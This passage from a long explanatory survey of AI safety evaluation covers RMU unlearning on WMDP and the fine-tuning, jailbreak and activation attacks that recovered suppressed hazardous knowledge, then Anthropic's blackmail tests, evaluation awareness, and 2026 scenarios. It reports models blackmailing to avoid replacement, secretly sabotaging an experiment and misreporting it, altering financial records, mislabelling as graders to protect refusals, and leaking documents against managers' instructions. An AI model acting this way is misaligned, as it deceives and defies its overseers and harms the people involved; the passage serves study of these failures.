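where h is the copy's activations for a token at the chosen layer and h₀ is the original model's. The forget term pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u, which has nothing to do with the token's meaning. The constant c sets how far away that point lies. The retain term penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text, which holds the model's other knowledge in place. For Zephyr, the developers gave it a weight α of 1,200. Training changes parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before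 it.

If the forget term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same signal for every hazardous token, whether the question was about viruses or software. In practice, the unlearned model answers hazardous questions with gibberish.

The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed the model's activations on hazardous topics in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. In further tests, the developers got the same performance with a random direction and found that the method worked by making the activations larger. Their first explanation of why it worked was wrong, as had also happened with defensive distillation.

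### Near-chance scores

The table shows accuracy before and after RMU for three openly available models. MMLU is the test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

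If Zephyr picked at random on every biology question it couldn't answer, the share it could answer fell from about 52% to about 8%. Its later score of 31.2% is close to chance but still above it, since random picks on 1,273 questions would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time.

RMU clearly improved on earlier methods. The best of the three earlier methods tested on Zephyr reduced biology accuracy only to 43.8%, and it lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered that score only to 7.10.

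The method was less precise than the MMLU averages suggest. Accuracy held up on college biology and college computer science but fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security. The Wikipedia articles used in training give little information about where the dangerous part of a subject ends. The developers had collected harmless biology and computing texts to help mark that boundary, but RMU worked better without them. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

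Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge remained in the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, on one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG got answers from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They concluded that RMU does not merely hide information superficially.

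Elsewhere the paper is less sure, saying that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because the training changes only three layers. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its accuracy. The paper considers this outside its threat model, on the grounds that a company can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

### The re-test of 2024

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach, as safety training does. They tested three protected versions of Zephyr:

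- the public RMU version
- one treated with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely
- one given ordinary safety training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which taught it to refuse questions on the hazardous topics

The researchers assumed far more access than RMU's developers had assumed. Their attacker could change the model's parameters, intervene in its activations and consult the original model or an equivalent. They acknowledged this difference but wanted to know whether the knowledge had been removed from the parameters. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could recover substantial accuracy without changing the parameters, or by training on text with little or no information about the hazardous topic.

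The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling the internal directions behind the protection | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
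| Removing a small share of the parameters | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Placing optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the capability for all three methods. These examples exclude the hazardous topics, though they may include general biology. After fine-tuning on ten of them, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten texts selected to leave out the subject could hardly contain 400 answers about it, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model's parameters.

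GCG had failed against RMU, which fills the model's activations with noise once the model detects a hazardous topic. According to Łucki and colleagues, the standard version of GCG fails under such noise even when a working input exists. Treating that failure as evidence of robustness repeats the mistake researchers made with obfuscated gradients in image classifiers. After modifying the attack, Łucki and colleagues found text that raised accuracy across the whole benchmark, although they had optimised it on only six questions.

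A model that recovers its score may still not give usable help. With some of this text, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers on hazardous topics were often wrong and overconfident. The text that worked best on the multiple-choice questions didn't always restore the ability to converse.

Unlearning did better than safety training in a test with the logit lens, a technique that converts activations from the middle of a model into words, as if they came from the last layer. In the original Zephyr, the right answers become readable at layer 19. After safety training they were still partly readable, with an accuracy of 48% in the paper's table and 56% in its text. With RMU, accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer. Unlearning had therefore cleared the answers from the model's intermediate steps much more thoroughly, which agrees with the earlier linear-probe result.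 Yet fine-tuning reversed RMU more completely than any other method. A plausible explanation is that RMU adds noise at an early layer, which stops the model from retrieving what its parameters still hold.

NPO resisted most of the tests better than the other two and showed signs of removing knowledge more deeply. It also reduced general ability more than RMU did, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%.

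### Three states behind one score

A score of 25% is compatible with three states. The knowledge may be absent, so that nothing in the parameters would let the model work out the answers. It may be suppressed, meaning the parameters still hold it but something the developer added keeps the model from using it. Or it may be present but undetectable by this test, because the model can express it in another form, such as a written answer, but not by choosing a letter.

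Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions with four lettered options each. Model A has never learned the subject. Model B has learned 50 of the answers, but it has also learned to scramble its output whenever it detects the subject. Model C has learned 50 of the answers too, but it can't match an answer to its letter.

| Model | Choosing a letter | Writing out the answer | Choosing a letter after training on harmless text |
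|---|---|---|---|
| A: absent | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B: suppressed | 25 | 0 | 63 |
| C: unreadable by this test | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The figures assume that the harmless training removes model B's block and teaches it nothing new. Model B then correctly answers the 50 questions it knows, plus about a quarter of the rest.

The standard WMDP test covers only the first column of results. According to Łucki and colleagues, a method called Embedding-Corrupted Prompts outperformed the others, including RMU, in 2024. It places a filter in front of the model but doesn't change the model, so any hazardous knowledge the model has remains.

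A model that refuses harmful open-ended requests may still answer multiple-choice questions on the same subject. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduced the success rate of harmful open-ended requests to a small Qwen model by 91.4%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper lists this among its limitations and attributes the reduction in successful requests mainly to refusals. Anyone who could narrow a problem down to a few candidate answers could still use the model to help pick the right one.

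Training an unlearned model on harmless text helps show whether its knowledge is suppressed or absent. Training on related text is harder to interpret, because a model that knew nothing would also improve if the text contained the answers. Testers can compare the unlearned model's rate of improvement with that of a model that never had the knowledge. They can also teach the unlearned model some of the facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger used this second test in 2024 on RMU and two other methods, and Łucki and colleagues report that facts not covered by the training also came back.

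Successful recovery shows that the knowledge was there. A failed attempt rules out only the method that the tester tried.

### Chance-level scores in late 2026

Researchers usually define perfect unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. No such model exists for WMDP, so *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) uses 25%, the score expected from random guessing, as the target. This target is convenient, but a model that had studied only ordinary biology might score higher because it could rule out some of the wrong options.

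*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, still presents near-chance accuracy as success. The method uses a model's unsupported statements to find about 1% of the units in each layer, then adds gates that turn those units down. Average accuracy fell to 24.4% on the three WMDP subjects and was 57.7% on MMLU. The gates leave the original parameters unchanged, so they suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same knowledge may also be stored elsewhere in the model, and they report separate tests that try to recover it.

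Their main results show another problem with treating lower accuracy as better. Li and colleagues had also provided a related task, in which the aim is to forget ordinary school and university subjects. The gated model scored 14.2% on economics, which the paper counts as the strongest forgetting of any method. But a model that had lost its knowledge of economics would get about 25% by guessing. A score well below that suggests the model still has some information about which answer is right and avoids it, unless it happens to favour answer letters that are rarely correct.

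*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explicitly suppresses unwanted knowledge. It inserts small adapters into a model and trains them to push the model's activations on the unwanted topic away from the original answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so removing the adapters restores the original computation. This may help a company that controls the model, because it can switch the knowledge back on for approved users. However, the method gives no protection against someone who has the model's files and can delete the adapters.

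Other recent papers have made retraining part of the test. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) measures WMDP accuracy again after further training to see whether the supposedly erased knowledge comes back.

### Resisting retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to produce a model that stays safe even when someone else fine-tunes it. The quantity that matters is then

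> recoverable accuracy = max over r of accuracy(r(θ))

where θ stands for the released parameters and r for any retraining run that the threat model allows. A tester who tries one run learns only that recoverable accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy it produced. A different run, with other data or larger steps, may recover more. An attack on an image classifier likewise gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

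Rando and colleagues consider the removal of hazardous knowledge harder to test than robustness to altered images, because the attacker can change both the input and the model. A tester must also make sure that the search isn't stalling on useless gradients for the parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an image. The tester has more settings to choose too, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. They report that Qi and colleagues broke many of the proposed defences in 2024 by exploiting how changes to the input and the parameters interact.

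Łucki and colleagues found that TAR, an early method, prevented some fine-tuning attacks but had no effect on others. They thought the approach behind Circuit Breakers was more promising than RMU's random noise, but Nasr's team broke Circuit Breakers in 2025 with ordinary text.

Researchers make stronger claims for newer methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found NPO highly vulnerable when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on samples of the removed biology texts. It reports that the knowledge did not come back when they used the paper's own training method. They varied the number of samples and the length of the training, which makes the test stronger than a single run. But the method's developers ran the test themselves, and the early results for RMU and Circuit Breakers also looked convincing until other teams designed new attacks.

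A retraining test can also be uninformative when unlearning had little effect. In the orthogonal-boundary experiments on Qwen, the method lowered WMDP accuracy by only about one percentage point before the 100-step retraining test, so there was almost nothing to recover, as the paper acknowledges.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Removing hazardous documents before training comes closest to the ideal that unlearning tries to imitate, because the model never learns from them. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can still fine-tune such a model on hazardous material. The attacker has to find that material first, however, whereas fine-tuning on a handful of harmless texts was enough to restore the hazardous knowledge after RMU.

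Filtering has drawbacks too. Developers have to decide what to leave out before a long and expensive training run, and people who only use or adapt the finished model have no say. Filtering everything on a subject is also hard. Rando and colleagues note that identical or nearly identical content can appear in many places in the vast training data, and that developers rarely publish what the data contains. Outsiders therefore can't easily check a claim that a model was never trained on a subject. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that a user supplies in the prompt.

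### When users cannot alter the model

RMU's developers designed it for closed models, which people use through a company's servers. They said malicious users could easily restore the knowledge in a model whose parameters they can download. By the standard Carlini and colleagues apply to image defences, recovering the knowledge through fine-tuning doesn't disprove a claim limited to closed models. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can run RMU again afterwards, which is practical because RMU needs only a few hundred training steps.

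On this view, suppressing the knowledge is as good as removing it as long as no user can reach it, which is hard to establish. No jailbreak, present or future, can reveal knowledge the model lacks, but suppression works only until someone finds an input that gets past it. Łucki and colleagues found such inputs for RMU, and anyone who has the text of one can use it without access to the model's internals.

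But finding it did require such access. An outsider would have to search by trial and error, or hope that text optimised on another model also worked on this one. Łucki's team didn't test either approach. They report that Doshi and Stickland recovered moderate amounts of the knowledge using only ordinary prompts against RMU and another method. RMU may therefore be a useful obstacle on a closed model, but these results contradict the stronger claim that an unlearned model stays safe after a jailbreak because the knowledge is gone.

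If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, the fair comparison is with refusal training. In the 2024 re-test, the RMU model lost far less general ability than the DPO version, scoring 57.1% on MMLU against 49.7%. It was somewhat less resistant to the optimised text, scoring 53.9% against 49.0%, where lower is better. The researchers trained the DPO version themselves, so a company with more resources might get better results from safety training.

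The reply doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, and some of the leading ones still do well on WMDP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports accuracies of 58.6% to 78.2% on the chemistry questions for the models it compares, with GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scoring highest. The report cautions that a high score doesn't by itself show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

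## The blackmail test and models that recognise tests

Refusal training and unlearning protect against people who misuse a model, but developers also test whether a model does harm on its own initiative. In 2025, Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional manager in up to 96% of runs. A year later, the company reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had done so in this test. But Haiku 4.5 had often written during such tests that the situation looked like a test, and Anthropic had declined at the time to publish its full results.

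### The 2025 scenarios

According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested 16 leading models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, as email agents in simulated companies. The models had access to sensitive company data and could send messages without human approval.

In the best-known scenario, the model reads the company's emails and learns that another model will soon replace it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to do anything wrong. It can accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair unless the manager cancels the plan. In *Anthropic finds answer*, an article for the German technology site Heise, Bölling reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

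In another scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death when they were threatened with replacement and their goal conflicted with his plans (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic called such behaviour agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts harmfully to pursue a goal or protect itself.

The 96% rate comes from one scenario that researchers built to make blackmail tempting, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 report on testing that model, states that the company had never seen Claude do anything comparably serious in the real world.

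### How the rate fell

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were chats without tool use, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. The researchers think that where safety training gives too little guidance, a model falls back on patterns in the text it first learned from, which includes science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

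The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of stories in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Training on these responses helped surprisingly little. It helped much more when the responses also explained why the unethical act would be wrong. To get such responses, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the prompt, then deleted them before training.

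A smaller, quite different set of examples worked just as well. In these, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a power grid's security chief asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

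The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The table shows how each kind of training changed the rate of misconduct, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | Average of three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
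| The same, with ethical reasoning | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

These rates come from different models and measures, so they are not successive reductions from 96%. The 1% for the advice examples follows from the detailed comparisons, while the paper's introduction gives zero.

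The result from the advice examples is the most encouraging because the examples don't resemble the test. A model that learns from them and then behaves well in the blackmail scenario has generalised. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on them also did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a related method, training a model on documents about its intended behaviour before the main safety training, also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

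### What Anthropic claimed and what the press reported

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the general public, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that these models never engage in blackmail. It also calls the full alignment of highly intelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and adds that Anthropic's testing can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% score applies to their current set of tests and doesn't guarantee anything about other situations.

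Bölling's article reported the perfect scores under the sentence "The problem is now considered solved", but didn't say who considered it solved. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic was still treating agentic misalignment as an active safety problem. Anthropic had claimed only a perfect score on one test and evidence that some of its training methods generalise.

The perfect scores are not all equally strong evidence of safety. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues write that this training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but that in situations far from its training the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, reported by the developer itself. The team warns that training on a test makes misalignment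 harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and later models by the broader methods, so their scores are better evidence of a real change. But these models may have learned about the blackmail scenarios in training, since the scenarios received wide press coverage. The models in the experiments couldn't have, because they had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the scenarios.

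### The results that Anthropic withheld

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* cites evaluation awareness as the reason for not reporting full results on an expanded version of the 2025 test. The expanded version has scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, and in all three Haiku 4.5 often said that it might be in a test.

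The suite consisted of many variants of the same three stories, so Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 recognised them as tests even when it did not say so. Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in a real situation of this kind, and described the scenarios as "largely invalidated". It reported only that the model had behaved well almost every time, with a handful of bad cases that might have come from misunderstanding the scenario.

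Anthropic ran the test anyway because a bad result would still have been worrying. A model that blackmails someone has clearly failed, even if it suspects a test. But if a model behaves well while suspecting a test, the tester can't tell whether it would behave well otherwise.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve this. Suppose a model would blackmail in 10% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. In 100 test runs, it recognises the test in 80 and says so in 40. It blackmails in two of the 20 runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, so the measured rate is 2%. If the tester discards the 40 runs in which the model mentioned a test, the rate rises to two in 60, or about 3.3%, a third of the true rate.

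Anthropic nevertheless thought it very unlikely that evaluation awareness was hiding an urgent problem in Haiku 4.5. The model is less capable than Anthropic's larger ones, and the similar Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in use. In the main automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations, only about 9% of conversations contained clear signs that the model suspected a test.

Neither version of *Teaching Claude why* discusses evaluation awareness in its main text, although both appeared seven months after the system card. The later claim doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier decision to withhold results, because the claim concerns blackmail, while the withheld results covered all three scenarios. But the public post cites Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score without mentioning that Anthropic had not trusted this kind of score for that model.

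### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic had met the same difficulty with Sonnet 4.5. When it ran about 52,000 prompts from the expanded suite, the model acted deceptively in response to only two. But outside testers noticed that the model often remarked on being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous remarks in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

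When the UK institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did no better than earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to mention tests more often without being better at spotting them.

Anthropic's researchers then used a tool that breaks down the model's activations, its internal numbers, into features that each respond to a particular kind of content. On the misalignment tests, several features linked to fake, fictional or machine-generated text were more active in the finished model than at an early stage of training.

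In a second analysis, they exaggerated what had changed since Sonnet 4. For each possible next word, they computed

> amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

With α at 1, the exaggerated model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its response. In one example, it called the scenario a trap, though the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests the ordinary model may detect some tests without mentioning them.

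To find out whether that affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed the relevant activity. They chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent the idea of a test or a fiction. Ten were features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting texts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model read and wrote, they then changed its activations h at every token:

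> h′ = h − c·v

Here v is the chosen direction and c is the strength of the suppression. If c is too small, the suppression has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted c by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

Misconduct increased in some of the tests, by an amount that depended on the scenario and the direction. The model mainly became more willing to help with misuse and to go along with leading scenarios. Even in the worst case, it misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and with most directions it misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests.

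In a later Anthropic experiment on the original blackmail scenario, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). That is far below the rates of the 2025 models, but it shows that the model's 0% rate depended partly on signals that might be absent in a real situation.

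The 7% is not an estimate of what the model would do in real life. It could be too low, because suppression may leave some of the model's recognition of the test intact. It could also be too high. One of the directions in the earlier experiment represents "fake or suspicious content". It becomes active when the model reads false statements and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud". Suppressing this direction might make a model less able to notice that a request is dishonest, so the model would misbehave more even if it had never thought about tests.

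The results also don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. The researchers found no increase in features related to deception or secrecy, although they don't consider this conclusive. They suspect a simpler mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. Either mechanism would mislead a tester, but this one is less worrying than a model hiding its intentions.

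There is also direct evidence of real improvement. Features linked to harmful AI characters became less active during training. Anthropic staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming, and an automated monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions found no increase in concerning behaviour. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that some parts of the evaluation look just like situations the model could meet in real use. The model can't tell that these are tests, and it improved on them too.

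The difficulty persists in newer models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found the model spoke of tests more often than its recent predecessors, although one automated measure showed the opposite. In response, Anthropic also examined the model's behaviour in internal use and in simulations it believed the model could not tell from real work, and those results looked good.

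### New scenarios in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for misconduct in situations that the 2025 test did not cover. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, in which an auditor model simulates the users and tools that another model deals with. They tested models from six companies and described four kinds of failure.

The first was covert sabotage. An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that will remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, and its manager tells it the decision is final. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported everything had gone as planned. It admitted the change only when the manager asked directly. Other models also blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but almost always told the team.

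In the second scenario, a founder who is closing his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 deleted the payment from the accounts at his request. In other runs it refused, and in one it warned the investors from the founder's computer after he told it to stop.

The third failure concerned models that grade other models. The researchers gave these graders 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "no", but the researchers also told the graders that conversations labelled "no" would help train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude models then often gave the wrong label, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the refusals.

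In the fourth scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that Anthropic was publishing a misleading safety result, and senior managers told it to drop the matter. It tried to contact outside auditors, but the system blocked the attempt. It then gave documents to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

The table gives rates for six of the models. The first three columns of figures and the last column show the number of runs out of 20, and the mislabelling rates come from 90 attempts per model.

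| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Altered financial records | Wrong label | Leaked information directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 83.3% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 62.2% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 82.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1.1% | 1 |

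These rates can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and repeatedly adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models. The conversations in the labelling experiment all involved refusals that Claude models are especially likely to defend. And by the researchers' method, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

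The labelling result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only one sentence at a time. When they said that the opposite label would count as a bad example, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, although the conversations and the right answers stayed the same. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline each reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Even with the option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases under the original wording. Many safety tests use models as judges, so such errors can distort other models' scores.

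None of this contradicts the claim that newer Claude models never blackmail anyone in the 2025 test. The fraud scenario doesn't concern agentic misalignment, because a model that helps a dishonest founder is following its user's wishes. The other three scenarios count against any broader claim that developers have solved agentic misalignment, because they involve models acting on their own judgement against the people in charge. Unlike in the blackmail scenario, the models in most of these cases were defending an ethical principle rather than protecting themselves.

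Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but they accept that it may have recognised the test without saying so.

A tester's own methods can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. For a case study in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulation on top of Petri in which a hypothetical version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works as a research assistant inside the company. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try again, and often does when the model refuses or shows signs of recognising a test, so one run may have several branches. If the model mentions a test in the first three of four branches but not in the last, awareness is absent when measured on the last branch alone, present when measured across any branch, and 75% when averaged over branches. The institute reports all three measures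 separately.

### Misconduct performed for researchers

Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. If a company's emails contain little besides a planned shutdown and a compromising secret, the expected next step is easy to guess. A model that treats the prompt as fiction may write that ending, and one that takes it for an experiment may produce the misconduct that researchers seem to be looking for. On this view, the 96% figure partly measured how readily models did what the scenario seemed to call for.

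Kutasov's team partly shares this view. They think Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The rate was still quite high under its own name, so playing another character doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs worked even though those stories were not about blackmail, which also fits the team's explanation.

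Lynch and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are suggestive too. It secretly sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model, and also most often said it might be in a test, which it did in 12 of 20 runs. But it committed sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

Anthropic also had reasons to prefer a dramatic scenario. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This explains why the scenario involved blackmail and an affair, but it doesn't show that the models were acting.

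If the models were acting, the fall to zero is also harder to interpret. It might partly reflect newer models no longer playing along with an obvious story, which would be weak evidence of how they behave when the stakes are real. But misconduct that starts as role-play can still do harm when an agent has real tools. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

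### Tests compared with real use

The most direct check on a test is to compare its results with what models do in real use. OpenAI has described a study that made this comparison for agents that receive a warning about an action. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The test remained useful for comparing models, even though it did not always show how often each would misbehave.

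The study also examined metagaming, in which a model reasons about how testers will judge it. Models that did this often respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave best when it detects a test. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on the purpose the model infers for the test. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test score too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

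OpenAI's account is a short summary without figures, and it is about warnings rather than blackmail. A company can collect many examples of agents ignoring warnings, but it may never see enough real opportunities for blackmail to make the same comparison.

OpenAI also tests models on real conversations. It removes identifying details, asks a new model to continue from the same point, and has another model simulate the responses of any tools. This provides fewer clues that the situation is a test than an invented story does, but errors in the simulated responses can still reveal it. The company warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise.

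Serious incidents in 2026 involved behaviour that the blackmail test doesn't cover. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The agents' assignment was to hack, and the incidents did not involve blackmail, so they don't contradict the perfect scores. But they do show that a good result on the blackmail test is weak evidence that an agent will stay within the limits of another task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which would mean that knowing they were in a test did not restrain them.

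OpenAI's finding supports using imperfect tests to compare models, as long as the models get different scores. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. The test can still reveal a model that gets worse, but it can't show which of these models is least likely to misbehave in real use.

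## What surveys of safety benchmarks found and what the failures are taken to show

Histories of failed tests can't show how common such failures are, because people choose those tests for having failed. Surveys that examine many benchmarks are less selective. Surveys published since 2024 found weaknesses that often have nothing to do with attackers. Researchers disagree about what these weaknesses imply, including whether work on attacks and defences is making progress and whether any score can measure safety.

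### Safety scores that follow ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible between models. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

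> capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · wⱼ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. The researchers reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and 0% no relation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

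| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Choosing the true answer over popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Handling sentences that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attack strings | Refusing despite the attack | −28.4% |
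| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

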